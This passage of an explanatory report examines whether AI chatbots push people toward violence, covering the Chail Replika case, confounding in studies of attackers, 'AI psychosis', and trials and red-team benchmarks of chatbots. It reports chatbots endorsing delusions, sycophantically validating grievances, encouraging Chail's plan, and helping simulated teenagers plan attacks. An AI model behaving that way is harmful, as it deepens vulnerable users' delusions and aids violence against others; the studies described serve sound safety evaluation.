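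In a police interview on 25 February 2022, Chail said that he gave himself up because he was no killer and had thought of "what the woman said", meaning Sarai. On 11 December the chatbot had written that his purpose was to live. Hilliard accepted this account and found that Chail abandoned the plan after remembering her words. If that is right, the chatbot that reassured him also helped to end the attempt. A list that records only whether a chatbot "encouraged" an attacker would omit this second effect.

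The explanation passes a hoop test, because the log for 11 December contains the remark. But the test was easy to pass, since someone looking back for a reason to have stopped could have found a suitable sentence among thousands of messages. His earlier statements also fit the explanation badly. He told the officer twice that he was there to kill the Queen. Later that day he told a nurse that killing her was his purpose, and on 26 December he told doctors that it was his life's purpose. Two months later he said that he had realized in the castle grounds that his purpose was not to kill anyone. Hilliard does not discuss this conflict.

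The evidence for Chail's explanation of his surrender is finely balanced, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the chatbot's remark is twice as likely to appear in the log if his explanation is true as if it is false, and his statements on the first two days are half as likely. The two ratios multiply to 1, so this evidence would not change an investigator's estimate. His illness might account for the conflicting statements, in which case they count for less. But he may have had other reasons to surrender. Chail told Brown that he had expected to be shot after he got over the first gate and was surprised when nothing happened. He may have lost his nerve when the scene he had imagined did not take place. The chatbot's remark is a plausible contributing cause of the surrender, and a judge's finding supports this, but much of the evidence is Chail's own account of his thoughts.

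### "Encouraged"

According to the headlines of both news reports, the chatbot encouraged Chail. That accurately describes some of its replies, and "That's very wise" is hard to read any other way. The evidence does not establish that he would have stayed away from Windsor without the chatbot, though many readers would take the headlines to mean this. Hilliard never states in his findings that the chatbot encouraged Chail. He treats Sarai mainly as part of Chail's delusions and as the reason Chail stopped.

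Singleton and colleagues explain that the prosecution highlighted the exchanges and shared them with journalists. A prosecutor has good reason to choose messages that show a serious intention to kill, and these are often the ones in which the chatbot went along with it. Neither report mentions the exchange in which the chatbot told Chail that his purpose was to live. Melley reports that Chail had thought about the assassination since adolescence, so the idea predated his use of the app. Neither report includes the two dates that most limit the chatbot's role. Chail bought the crossbow on 9 November and first opened Replika on 2 December.

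## How can a chatbot's effect be told apart from the person's earlier troubles?

In Chail's case, the plan came before the chatbot use. In most cases the order of events is less clear. A man may lose his job, sleep badly, see less of his friends, grow suspicious of his neighbours and start talking to a chatbot late into the night, all within a few months. If he then attacks someone, the conversations may have contributed, or they may have been another result of problems he already had.

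### Three diagrams that fit the same facts

Epidemiologists draw such possibilities as diagrams in which an arrow means "causes". If a study found that attackers had used chatbots more heavily than other people, at least three diagrams would fit:

- Influence: heavy chatbot use → violence.
- Confounding: earlier trouble → heavy chatbot use, and earlier trouble → violence. The trouble might be isolation, a grievance or early psychosis. It makes heavy use and violence occur together even if neither affects the other.
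- Reverse causation: a developing illness or intention → heavy chatbot use. The man talks to the chatbot so much because he is falling ill or already planning an attack.

Early psychosis can appear in either of the last two diagrams, depending on the question. If it leads to chatbot use, it is reverse causation when the question is whether chatbots cause psychosis, but a confounder when the question is whether they cause violence. Answering either question requires knowing the person's mental state before the heavy use began.

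The diagrams can also be true at the same time. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, an article on possible mechanisms, calls it "equally plausible" that existing psychiatric vulnerability leads to intensive chatbot use, which makes the illness worse.

There is some evidence that earlier troubles lead to heavy AI use. Buck and Maheux (2026), in *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, analysed a July 2025 survey of 952 Americans aged 18 to 25. A screening questionnaire for early psychotic symptoms put 267 of them at elevated risk. About 90% of this group had used generative AI, much the same as the 88% of the rest. But among users, 22.0% of the elevated-risk group used it several times a day, compared with 9.9% of the others. People with more distressing symptoms were also more likely to turn to AI for emotional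 support.

Buck and Maheux questioned everyone only once, so the survey can't show whether the symptoms or the heavy use came first. A high score is only a reason for a fuller assessment, not a diagnosis. Having ever used a chatbot, the crudest measure of exposure, was almost unrelated to psychosis risk in this survey. Heavy or emotional use is a more relevant measure for anyone studying attackers, but confounding is also likely to be worst for that measure.

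### Mental illness among terrorists

Researchers have debated for about 50 years whether one kind of earlier trouble, mental illness, leads to terrorism. *A False Dichotomy?* (Corner and Gill, 2014) compared 119 lone-actor terrorists with a matched sample of group-based terrorists and found that the odds of mental illness were 13.49 times higher among the lone actors.

That does not mean that lone actors were 13 times as likely to be ill, because a ratio of odds can be much larger than a ratio of probabilities. A later study, *An analysis of terrorist attack perpetrators in England and Wales* (Kenyon, Binder and Baker-Beall, 2024), used specialist risk assessments of 143 people convicted of extremist offences. Police Professional's *Differences between lone, pair and group terror attackers analysed in study* reports that 57% of the lone actors had a mental illness, neurodivergence or a personality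 disorder, compared with 10% of the group actors. Lone actors were therefore 5.7 times as likely to have one of these conditions, but their odds of having one were about 12 times as high.

Neither comparison shows that illness makes people violent, because both compared terrorists with other terrorists. Part of the gap may come from how terrorist groups recruit. The Provisional IRA reportedly looked for psychologically robust members who were less likely to turn informer. If groups reject people who are ill, those who attack anyway have to act alone, and illness would then affect whether people attack alone rather than whether they attack at all. Some white supremacist groups, however, accept or even prefer recruits with mental health problems.

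The gap between lone and group actors also depends on whether researchers count symptoms or diagnoses. *Radicalisation in adolescents* (Kasinathan and Parsons, 2024) describes a European study of convicted terrorists that counted symptoms and found no significant difference between the two groups. Symptoms were present in 81% of young offenders and 73% of adults, which left less room for lone and group actors to differ.

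*Mental disorder, psychological problems and terrorist behaviour*, a 2022 review by Sarma, Carthy and Cox, examined whether terrorists have more mental health difficulties than other people. It covered 56 papers and 13,648 terrorists. In the 18 studies of diagnosed disorders, 17.4% of terrorists had had one at some point in their lives, compared with about 29% of the general population. When the review included milder and undiagnosed problems, the figure was 36.1% for lone actors and 20.5% for other terrorists. Sarma and colleagues concluded that the evidence does not support a general link between mental health difficulties and terrorism. They thought it unclear whether even the lone actors' rate was higher than the general population's.

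This doesn't rule out a link between psychological difficulties and terrorism. Studies that relied on news reports and other public sources found such difficulties in 21.2% of terrorists, while those that used interviews or restricted files found them in 39.1%. The 29% for the general population came from structured psychiatric interviews, so gaps in the public sources could be hiding a higher rate among terrorists. But the 39.1% includes milder problems that the 29% leaves out, so those two figures aren't directly comparable either.

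### Compared with whom?

Only nine papers in the review compared terrorists with people who were not terrorists, and three of those used overlapping samples. Sarma and colleagues rated all nine as having a high risk of bias. Nearly all the comparison groups were other offenders, and the groups differed too much for the reviewers to combine the results. The table shows some of these results beside Corner and Gill's.

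| Terrorists studied | Compared with | Odds ratio for mental health difficulties | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone actors | Terrorists in groups | 13.49 | Corner and Gill |
| European lone actors | Other homicide offenders | 3.13 | Sarma and colleagues |
| Lone actors, in three studies | Mass killers or lone attackers without an ideological motive | 0.68 to 0.73 | Sarma and colleagues |
| Convicted terrorists in Iraq | People from the community | 1.96 (antisocial personality disorder) | Sarma and colleagues |
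| The same Iraqi terrorists | Convicted murderers | 0.51 (antisocial personality disorder) | Sarma and colleagues |
| French minors convicted of terrorist association | Other young offenders in detention | 0.05 | Sarma and colleagues |

The Iraqi study illustrates this most clearly because it compares the same 160 terrorists with both murderers and people in the community. The terrorists' odds of antisocial personality disorder were about half those of the murderers and about twice those of people in the community, although the difference from the community could be due to chance. A newspaper could use this study to report that the disorder is unusually common or unusually rare among terrorists, depending on which comparison it chose.

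The ratio of 3.13 for European lone actors depends on how missing records are counted. The researchers had no information about mental illness for 202 of the 300 homicide offenders. The ratio is 3.13 if all 202 are counted as having no mental illness, but about 0.6 if they are left out, which reverses the result.

Comparisons with the general public vary just as much. A study by Ramon Spaaij and Mark Hamm, reported by Medical Xpress (2014), found identifiable mental health problems in 40% of 98 American lone attackers, compared with 1.5% of the general population. Those figures give an odds ratio of about 44. Replacing the 1.5% with the 29% that Sarma and colleagues used lowers the ratio to about 1.6. The 1.5% presumably covers only severe illness, which would make it the wrong benchmark for a category as broad as "mental health problems".

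Tracking a person's behaviour as their illness improves can be more informative than any of these ratios. Kasinathan and Parsons describe 20 adolescents whom a French psychiatric unit assessed for radicalization, four of whom had a psychotic disorder. The more intense these four patients' symptoms were, the more they tried to convert others to radical beliefs. Both the symptoms and the attempts to convert others declined gradually after antipsychotic treatment. This suggests that illness was driving the behaviour, though there were only four patients and other things in their lives may have changed during treatment. The other 16 had different problems, including conduct disorder, social anxiety and violence at home.

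### An association that vulnerability alone can produce

If earlier troubles lead to both heavy chatbot use and violence, heavy users will be more violent than other people even if chatbots have no effect. In a hypothetical population of a billion people, chatbots don't change anyone's risk of violence, and 2% of people are highly vulnerable. Over some period, vulnerable people commit 100 attacks per million and everyone else commits one per million. Of the vulnerable people, 40% are heavy chatbot users, compared with 10% of the rest.

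| | Heavy users | Their attacks | Other people | Their attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly vulnerable | 8 million | 800 | 12 million | 1,200 |
| Everyone else | 98 million | 98 | 882 million | 882 |
| Total | 106 million | 898 | 894 million | 2,082 |
| Attacks per million people | | 8.5 | | 2.3 |

Heavy users commit attacks at about 3.6 times the rate of other people. This difference arises entirely because vulnerable people make up 7.5% of heavy users but only 1.3% of the rest. It disappears when heavy users are compared with other people who are equally vulnerable. Whether or not they are heavy users, vulnerable people commit 100 attacks per million people, and everyone else commits one per million.

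Real researchers would not have such a complete table, because many vulnerable people have never seen a doctor or told anyone how they feel. Suppose medical records identify half of the vulnerable people, both among heavy chatbot users and among everyone else. Among people with no such record, heavy users would still appear to have 2.9 times the risk of others. Even if the records identified 90% of vulnerable people, the ratio among people without a record would be 1.6. A study described as having "controlled for mental illness" may therefore have removed only part of the confounding.

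But confounding can explain an association only up to a certain size. In this example, vulnerable people are about 5.6 times as common among heavy users as among others, so the false ratio could not exceed 5.6, even if vulnerable people committed every attack. If a real study found that heavy users had ten times the risk, this kind of vulnerability could not fully explain it. The false ratio is also smaller if vulnerable people are less drawn to chatbots. With Buck and Maheux's 22% and 9.9% in place of 40% and 10%, it would be about 1.9. That calculation is only illustrative, since more than a quarter of their sample was at elevated risk and the survey did not measure violence.

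### Influence on people who are already vulnerable

A person's earlier troubles don't rule out the chatbot as a cause, because an influence may act only on vulnerable people. Suppose that heavy use doubles the risk for vulnerable people and has no effect on anyone else. The 8 million vulnerable heavy users would then commit 1,600 attacks instead of 800. The chatbot would be a cause of the 800 additional attacks, even though every one of those attackers had serious earlier troubles.

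Epidemiologists call it effect modification when the size of an effect depends on some other characteristic of the person. Researchers try to remove the influence of a confounder because it distorts the comparison, but an effect modifier is part of how the cause works, so they should report the effect separately for each kind of person. In this second example, there would be about 1.7 times as many attacks if everyone were a heavy user as there would be if nobody were. That average describes neither group, because heavy use doubles the risk for vulnerable people and does not change it for everyone else.

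Vulnerable people could also account for most of the harm without being especially easy to influence. If heavy use doubled everyone's risk, it would add 800 attacks by vulnerable people and only 98 by the far larger number of others. Nearly nine in ten of the additional attacks would then be by people with earlier troubles.

Several researchers have proposed that some people are more open to influence than others. Sarma and colleagues discuss a typology of lone actors that includes a "susceptible" type, whose impulsivity and psychiatric disorder may lead them to radicalize quickly in response to their surroundings. Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, suggest treating intense chatbot use as a possible behavioural addiction that interacts with vulnerability to psychosis. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, propose that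 chatbots amplify delusions by mirroring the user's language, producing highly personal content and agreeing too readily. They acknowledge that these features don't explain why only a minority of users are affected, and point to factors such as lack of sleep, drug use and a family history of psychosis. These hypotheses are reasonable, but none of the three shows how much more a chatbot affects a vulnerable person than anyone else.

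### Triggering, worsening and hastening

A chatbot could trigger an illness or intention that the person would not otherwise have developed, worsen one that already existed, or hasten one that would have developed later. Augustin and colleagues use a typology by Flathers and colleagues that has names for the first two. The chatbot is a "catalyst" when new symptoms appear in a previously healthy person and an "amplifier" when existing symptoms get worse. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* lists the typology's two other roles, a "co-author" that helps develop a harmful story and merely the "object" of a delusion. For example, a man may have the delusion that a chatbot is spying on him, but the chatbot may have had no part in making him ill.

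Telling whether a chatbot triggered a person's troubles or worsened existing ones requires good evidence from before they used it. Even the unusually full record on Chail is not enough to settle this, because he joined Replika during the months when, according to the judge, his psychosis began.

A trigger is also easy to find in hindsight. Kasinathan and Parsons cite a study of 33 radicalized Australian adolescents in which some event, such as a bereavement, a break-up or a humiliating police search, appeared to start or speed up the process in 88% of cases. But many teenagers go through a break-up without becoming extremists. Similarly, investigators who look for a decisive conversation in an attacker's chat log will often find one that seems decisive.

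Whether a study detects that chatbot use hastened psychosis can depend on how long the study lasts. Suppose two groups of equal size each include ten people who will become psychotic over the next ten years, one in each year. If heavy chatbot use brings every onset in one group forward by a year, two people in that group will have fallen ill by the end of the first year, compared with one in the other group. A one-year study would find that heavy use doubled the risk. A ten-year study that counted only total cases would find no effect, because ten people in each group would have fallen ill. Yet an earlier crisis can do lasting harm, particularly if it comes before anyone has noticed that the person needs treatment.

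### Symptoms that the chatbot may have produced

One way to address confounding is to compare people who have the same symptoms, as each row of the table does. This works only if the symptoms began before they started using the chatbot.

The same table could describe a world in which chatbots are dangerous. Suppose "highly vulnerable" now means "delusional when a researcher examined them", the groups were alike at the start, and heavy use caused the extra delusions among heavy users. The 3.6-fold risk would then be a real effect of the chatbot, because the delusions it caused led to attacks. But delusional heavy users would still be no more violent than other delusional people, so a researcher who compared only people with the same symptoms would wrongly conclude that the chatbot had no effect. Because the numbers are the same in both worlds, a researcher can tell them apart only by finding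 out whether people became highly vulnerable before or after they started using the chatbot heavily.

A mediator is a factor through which a cause affects an outcome, and adjusting for it removes that part of the effect from the estimate. Martin, the invented man who attacked an official, lost his job before he began his nightly conversations with the chatbot, so a study of men like him should adjust for job loss. He stopped phoning his sister during the months he used the chatbot, perhaps because of it. If researchers matched him with equally isolated men, they would miss any harm the chatbot did by isolating him.

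It is harder to establish which came first when a person's troubles and chatbot use influence each other. A man's suspicions in March may lead him to use a chatbot more in April, which may make him more suspicious in May. His suspicions are then a confounder at one point and a mediator at another, so measuring them once isn't enough. Researchers would need dated measurements throughout, and would have to adjust at each stage only for what came earlier. In the 185 reports that Morrin and colleagues analysed, the median duration of chatbot use was 12 months, long enough for this cycle to occur.

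### Is "AI psychosis" a condition of its own?

Psychiatrists are debating a similar question about AI-associated delusions. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* notes that the popular label "AI psychosis" is not a formal diagnosis. In their 2026 article, Au Yeung and colleagues set out the case for and against making it one.

One argument for a new diagnosis is that the reported cases look unusual. Most involve delusions, but hallucinations are rare and the disordered speech typical of some psychoses is not prominent. People withdraw from family and friends but remain intensely sociable with the chatbot. Delusions about technology are old, but in these cases the technology appears to have replied and helped develop the belief. Au Yeung and colleagues also think a recognized condition could prompt doctors to ask about chatbots, give researchers common criteria and put pressure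 on companies to reduce the harm.

Psychiatrists can, however, already describe many of these episodes with existing diagnoses, such as acute and transient psychotic disorder, and record chatbot use as a contributing stress. The content of delusions has long followed the technology of the day, from radio and television to satellites. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* describes patients who felt that social media platforms or smartphones were reading their thoughts. A chatbot might likewise supply the theme of delusions in someone who would have become ill anyway. Au Yeung and colleagues also warn that people may interpret their experiences through a label they first saw online. That would make patients' accounts of what made them ill less reliable as evidence.

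The unusual symptoms are a reason to take the new diagnosis seriously, but they do not establish a cause. They may partly reflect how journalists and support groups find cases. A chatbot could also change the content of a person's delusions without making that person more likely to become delusional.

The conversations themselves don't settle the question either. Augustin and colleagues cite an analysis by Moore and colleagues of 391,562 messages from 19 users' chat logs, in which conversations tended to continue after the chatbot endorsed a delusion. The endorsement may have kept users talking, but users who were already more convinced may also have drawn more agreement from the chatbot and had more to say. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) notes that users' delusions might have developed in much the same way whatever the chatbot replied. It adds that contradicting a delusion instead of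 agreeing with it often doesn't work.

A single patient can provide better evidence if the symptoms come and go with chatbot use, as the French adolescents' preaching did with their illness. Pierre and colleagues reported the first published clinical case of new-onset AI-associated psychosis, which nearly fits this pattern. The patient recovered, then relapsed after going back to the chatbot. But the patient had also stopped taking antipsychotic drugs, which could have led to a relapse without any chatbot. Augustin and colleagues conclude that no reported case has established that a chatbot caused delusions. It remains unclear whether AI triggered the illness in these cases, amplified it or merely became part of its content. Morrin is an author of Augustin and colleagues' article, Au Yeung and colleagues' article and the analysis of 185 reports, so the similar caution in all three does not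 come from independent teams.

A new diagnosis could even make the causal question harder to answer. If doctors diagnosed "AI psychosis" only in people who had used chatbots intensively, every patient would be a heavy user, and a count of patients would have the same flaw as a list of attackers who used chatbots. Au Yeung and colleagues' most useful proposal for avoiding this needs no new diagnosis. They want doctors to ask every patient with new psychosis, mania or a marked change in behaviour about chatbot use, including how long it has gone on and what happens when the person stops.

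## What do experiments show about the steps that come before violence?

Randomly assigning people to different chatbots is a more rigorous experiment than asking patients to stop using one and watching what happens. Random assignment spreads people with earlier troubles roughly evenly across the groups, which largely removes confounding. The chatbot use also comes before whatever the researchers measure, which largely rules out reverse causation.

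Nobody can run such an experiment on violence itself. No ethics committee would let researchers assign an angry, isolated man to a chatbot they expected to make him more dangerous. If he began to talk about killing someone, the researchers would have to intervene.

An experiment that measured attacks would also need an impractical number of participants. Suppose one person in a million commits an attack in a given year, and a certain kind of chatbot doubles that risk. Researchers would need more than 23 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If they recruited only people with a hundred times the usual risk, they would still need about 235,000 in each group.

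Researchers therefore measure earlier steps. Some run trials that record how a conversation changes people's attitudes or intentions. Others send chatbots messages from invented users and score the replies.

### Trials with people

The experimental research closest to the subject of grievance is about ordinary quarrels. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues report two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, people read a chatbot's response to a hypothetical conflict. In the other, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a live chatbot. In each experiment, some participants got a sycophantic chatbot and others got one that did not automatically take their side.

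Participants who got the sycophantic chatbot were less willing to repair the conflict, for instance by apologizing. Their willingness was 28% lower in the hypothetical experiment and 10% lower in the live one. The live result is the better guide to real use, but its margin of error is wide, with a plausible drop of about 4% to 15%.

An exploratory analysis suggests this happened because the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel or consider that person's point of view. When Martin's sister argued with him about the official, she used to bring up the official's point of view. A chatbot could therefore do some harm by leaving out the other side, even if it writes nothing hostile.

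Participants also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more, rated its answers more highly and said they were more likely to use it again. This is the "dependence" in the title, but saying they would return is much weaker evidence of dependence than returning every night for eight months. Still, if people prefer the chatbot that makes them less conciliatory, those who most need to hear another view may be the least likely to choose a chatbot that offers one.

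Other trials have measured political attitudes. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. Short conversations with a chatbot that agreed with participants made their views more extreme and more certain, and conversations with one that disagreed had the opposite effect. "Extreme" here means far from the middle of a rating scale, so someone who moves from supporting a policy to strongly supporting it has become more extreme without coming any closer to accepting violence.

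Research on conspiracy theories shows even more clearly that the direction of the effect depends on what the chatbot does. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 Americans talk to a chatbot that argued against a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months.

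In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues told a chatbot to argue either for or against a conspiracy theory the participant was unsure about. Among 2,724 Americans, the chatbot was about as effective at raising belief as at lowering it. A later conversation that corrected the false claims reversed the increase.

Many participants in these experiments changed their minds within minutes, which suggests that people do not merely filter a chatbot's messages through what they already believe. Conversations with a chatbot about extreme ideas can also weaken those ideas, so such conversations do not seem to be harmful in themselves. A record of an attacker's long conversations with a chatbot about a conspiracy theory is therefore little use until someone has read the chatbot's replies.

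In the second of these trials, the researchers told the chatbot which side to take. Whether a chatbot will promote a harmful idea when a user asks is a separate matter, and it varies between models. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research organization FAR.AI, examined this. In August 2025, several leading models tried to persuade people of conspiracy theories almost every time, and even the most cautious model attempted persuasion on plainly harmful topics in about a quarter of cases. That rate was near zero for two later models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, while Google's Gemini had got worse. FAR.AI counted attempts, whether or not they would have convinced anyone.

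### Tests with scripted and simulated users

Simulated users let researchers study conversations that they could never ethically arrange with a real person in crisis. Four such tests differ mainly in where the user's messages come from. *The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso et al., 2025) used scripts written by a clinician. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani et al., 2026) had a language model play the user. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock et al., 2026) replayed messages from real people who had reported delusions or other psychological harm. For *Radicalisation in closed loops* (2026), analysts at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organization, posed as users drawn to extremism.

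| Test | The user's side of the conversation | What the figures measure | Lowest-risk result | Highest-risk result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Psychogenic Machine* | 16 scripts of 12 messages | Average score for confirming delusions, from 0 to 2 | 0.26 (Claude Sonnet 4) | 1.34 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| *Lost in Delusion* | A language model playing 30 invented people | Replies that went along with a delusion | Under 5% (Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5) | 53% to 61% (three smaller open models) |
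| *DelusionEval* | Real messages from 18 people | Replies showing delusion-related behaviour | 11% (GPT-5.4-mini) | 70% (Grok 4.20, non-reasoning version) |
| ISD's test | Two analysts | Higher-risk replies | About 1 in 30 (mainstream systems together) | 162 of 180 (Gab.ai's Arya) |

The models differ greatly, so a study of attackers would have to record which chatbot each person used. It would also have to record the date, because companies have already replaced many of the models in the table.

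### Scripts that cannot change course

Au Yeung and colleagues wrote two versions of each script. In both, the user begins with loneliness or curiosity, develops a delusion and finally asks for help acting on it. One version states the delusion and the harmful intention openly, while the other disguises them as reasonable requests. Another language model scored eight chatbots' replies for confirming the delusion, enabling harm and suggesting outside help.

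The chatbots' average score for confirming delusions was 0.91, where 1 means carrying on without agreeing or disagreeing. The chatbots suggested help in about a third of the replies where it was appropriate, and never suggested it in 51 of the 128 conversations. They did worse when users disguised their intentions.

One pair of scripts involves harm to other people. GPT-5 scored 0.17 out of 2 for enabling harm when the intention was open and 1.83 when it was disguised. At least six of the eight models scored 1.5 or more in the disguised version. Each model went through each script only once, so these scores may partly reflect how the scripts were worded. But they are consistent with the Florida State University log, in which ChatGPT answered practical questions from a man who did not say what he was about to do.

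A more basic limitation of a script is that the invented user sends the same next message whatever the chatbot replies. Even if the chatbot answered the eighth message well enough to have persuaded many real people to phone a friend, the user would still ask for help with the plan in the tenth. The test therefore can't show whether a chatbot's replies would move someone toward violence or away from it.

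Aquilina and colleagues partly addressed this by having a language model write the user's messages as the conversation went on. But they decided in advance when the user would become more distressed, and they ended every conversation with four messages about self-harm, suicide or harming others. A chatbot's replies could therefore change how the user worded the messages, but not whether the user became more distressed or raised these subjects.

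Their design is better suited to testing what causes chatbots to fail. Each invented person appeared in two equally distressed versions, only one of which was delusional. In the version without delusions, all six models went along with false beliefs in fewer than 6% of replies. In the delusional version, some models endorsed the beliefs in more than half their replies and were far less likely to suggest help, although they recognized the distress about as often. Because the versions were otherwise closely matched, it is reasonable to conclude that the delusional content caused the difference.

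Telling the models to assess the user's distress before replying did not solve the problem. The models did better when they first assessed whether the user was delusional and then received guidance on how to respond. A company could use this result to improve its product, but it doesn't show how a delusional person would react to the better replies.

### Real conversations, replayed

DelusionEval uses real chat logs rather than invented users. Moore and colleagues gave newer models 589 excerpts from 18 people's logs and had them write the next reply. A language model then checked each reply for 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion, expressing romantic love or discouraging violence. Its labels matched human raters' labels 77.9% of the time, so small differences between models may mean little. The logs come from the same collection as the 391,562 messages that Augustin and colleagues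 discussed, so the two analyses are not independent evidence about how chatbots behave with delusional users.

Every newer model showed delusion-related behaviour less often than the original chatbots, which showed it in 86.2% of replies. Much of this difference arises because Moore and colleagues chose stretches of conversation in which the original chatbot had behaved badly. When they gave the same conversations to GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, its rate was only 50.3%. The fall from 50.3% to GPT-5.4's 15.6% is a fairer measure of progress, and is still large.

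Published extracts from an attacker's chat log can mislead in the same way. Rerunning the same prompts could show whether a reply was typical or a rare lapse, but not whether it affected the person who read it.

Chatbots also did worse in longer conversations. When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages from the same conversation, chatbots failed to discourage self-harm in suicidal users 41.1% of the time, up from 30.0%. GPT-5.4 also discouraged violence less often as the conversation grew longer. Tests with ten or twelve messages may therefore understate the risk for people who have used a chatbot for months.

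The results for one small model, Qwen3.5-9B, show why a single safety score would be misleading. It was the least sycophantic of all the models and rarely encouraged delusions. But it discouraged harm in only 5.0% of the relevant replies, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5.4, so a man with a violent plan might get no objection from it.

### Tests about extremism

Most of the invented users so far were deluded or distressed, and few had a political cause. In a test described in Tech and Social Cohesion's *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop*, ISD's analysts posed as people with antisemitic, misogynistic or anti-migrant grievances. They began parallel conversations with the same prompts and then adapted their questions to the answers. Arya, a chatbot from the far-right platform Gab, told a user who feared crime by migrants to arm his household, and it sometimes added conspiracy theories unprompted.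 Companion apps were more likely than general assistants to validate a user's views uncritically, and only Claude consistently tried to calm the conversation.

The average risk score of the mainstream systems rose from 1.6 at the beginning of a conversation to 2.1 at the end. Their safeguards may have weakened, or the analysts, who were free to change their questions, may have asked later ones that were harder to answer well. Replaying fixed conversations, as Moore and colleagues did, makes it easier to tell these explanations apart.

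The Elevate benchmark, a standard set of tests from the Christchurch Call Foundation, also deals with extremism. The foundation grew out of the response to the 2019 attack in which a terrorist murdered 51 worshippers at two New Zealand mosques. Mackenzie Rice, an adviser there, described the benchmark in an interview with Jankowicz (2026), *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*. Rice's team noticed that most safety work on terrorism dealt with whether AI helps people plan attacks or make propaganda. They wanted to test what happens earlier, while a person's motivation is still developing.

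The team tested 11 chatbots with two kinds of conversation. In "exploration" conversations, the user looks for information, and the chatbot should detect signs of danger and refuse the request or limit its answer. In "expression" conversations, the user airs a grievance, and the chatbot should avoid making it more ideological. The two kinds roughly correspond to supplying information and strengthening a belief.

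Windeler and Rice, in *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, explain how the foundation and its partner, Digital Public Square, developed the method. The two organizations based the simulated users' opening messages on research into real extremist material. A panel that included practitioners who work with people leaving violent movements checked how realistic the messages were. AI systems and human judges scored the conversations, with the experts' scores as the standard.

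A chatbot fails an Elevate conversation if most of the judges fail it. Rice explains that the team did not require unanimity because people disagree about when venting becomes dangerous. That is sensible, but a narrow majority then counts the same as a unanimous verdict. Anyone who uses the results to argue that a particular chatbot is dangerous should check how close the votes were, especially in the "expression" conversations, where judges are likely to disagree most.

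Rice also told Jankowicz that avoiding this discussion leads to harms like those at Tumbler Ridge and Florida State University. Elevate can't establish that, though it could show that a chatbot tends to inflame grievances.

Tests of practical help are simpler to interpret. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ten popular chatbots. Researchers posed as 13-year-old boys planning attacks, and eight of the chatbots were willing to help. The test shows that a real boy could have got such help, but not that the help would have made him more capable of carrying out an attack.

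### When "harm" is a score

All these tests measure what chatbots write, not what a person does afterwards, though some of the scoring labels make this easy to forget.

Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, started with 18 reported cases in which they considered that AI had contributed to serious harm. Three concerned homicide. They used GPT-5 to turn the cases into 2,160 scenarios with users of different ages, sexes and incomes, and ran each scenario with four models. GPT-5-mini then classified the replies by whether they made further harm more or less likely, and put 37% of the scored replies in the "worsens" category.

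The users were simulated, so nobody's condition actually got worse. The figure is a prediction by GPT-5-mini, a language model that did not see the earlier conversation. The scenarios also assume that the chatbot caused the harm, which a sceptic would dispute. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues kept what the chatbot allegedly did wrong in each original case as the cause of harm in the new ones. If a newspaper had overstated the chatbot's role in one case, the mistake would have carried over into 120 scenarios.

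The scenarios are still a good way to find bad replies before a vulnerable person receives them. A company does not need proof that a reply has caused a murder before stopping its chatbot from giving it, but explaining a particular murder requires more evidence than the scenarios provide.

### The terrorist persona on Character.AI

Jonathan Hall, the UK government's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, ran a much smaller test on Character.AI, an app on which users create and talk to invented personalities. Allen (2025) describes the test in *Could Chatbots Seduce Us into Extremism?*, a reply for the Global Network on Extremism and Technology. Hall talked to a chatbot that its creator had presented as a senior Islamic State commander. It praised the group and tried to recruit him. Hall then created a short-lived Osama bin Laden chatbot, which also expressed extremist beliefs.

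In a report to Parliament in July 2025, Hall warned that "terrorist chatbots could provide a new radicalisation dynamic", and cited the popularity of sexual chatbots as a sign of this. Hall did not say that this had already happened.

Allen agrees that Hall's concern is reasonable but finds the evidence thin. The Islamic State persona was apparently satire or provocation, and there is no sign that terrorists made it. People's fondness for romantic chatbots is also weak evidence that they would be drawn to a terrorist one. Allen thinks a better argument is that criminals have already built chatbots for fraud and hacking, which suggests that a capable terrorist group could build one for recruitment.

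Allen's conversations with the personas produced mixed results. One based on the fascist philosopher Julius Evola recommended an Australian neo-Nazi organization as a place to start. Another, whose name played on that of the Christchurch attacker, claimed to be a thermal camera from the future and exploded into glitter. The personas' names and descriptions are evidently a poor guide to how they behave, so counting the extremist-sounding personas on a platform would not measure the danger.

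Allen's most important objection is that a human recruiter can approach someone who is not looking for extremism, while a chatbot persona on an app usually has to wait for a user to open it. A person who chooses to talk to a chatbot posing as an Islamic State commander may already be sympathetic, curious or joking. The same selection problem complicates the real cases, and Hall's test could not address it because the only human participant was a terrorism lawyer who had gone looking for an extremist chatbot. The lawyer was not recruited, but that does not show whether anyone else would be.

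Allen's essay calls Jaswant Singh Chail's case the only confirmed one in which a chatbot aided someone's self-radicalization. That claims too much, because Chail was already planning his attack when he joined Replika.

### From a reply to an attack

To get from any of these experiments to Martin's knife attack, one has to assume something at each of four steps.

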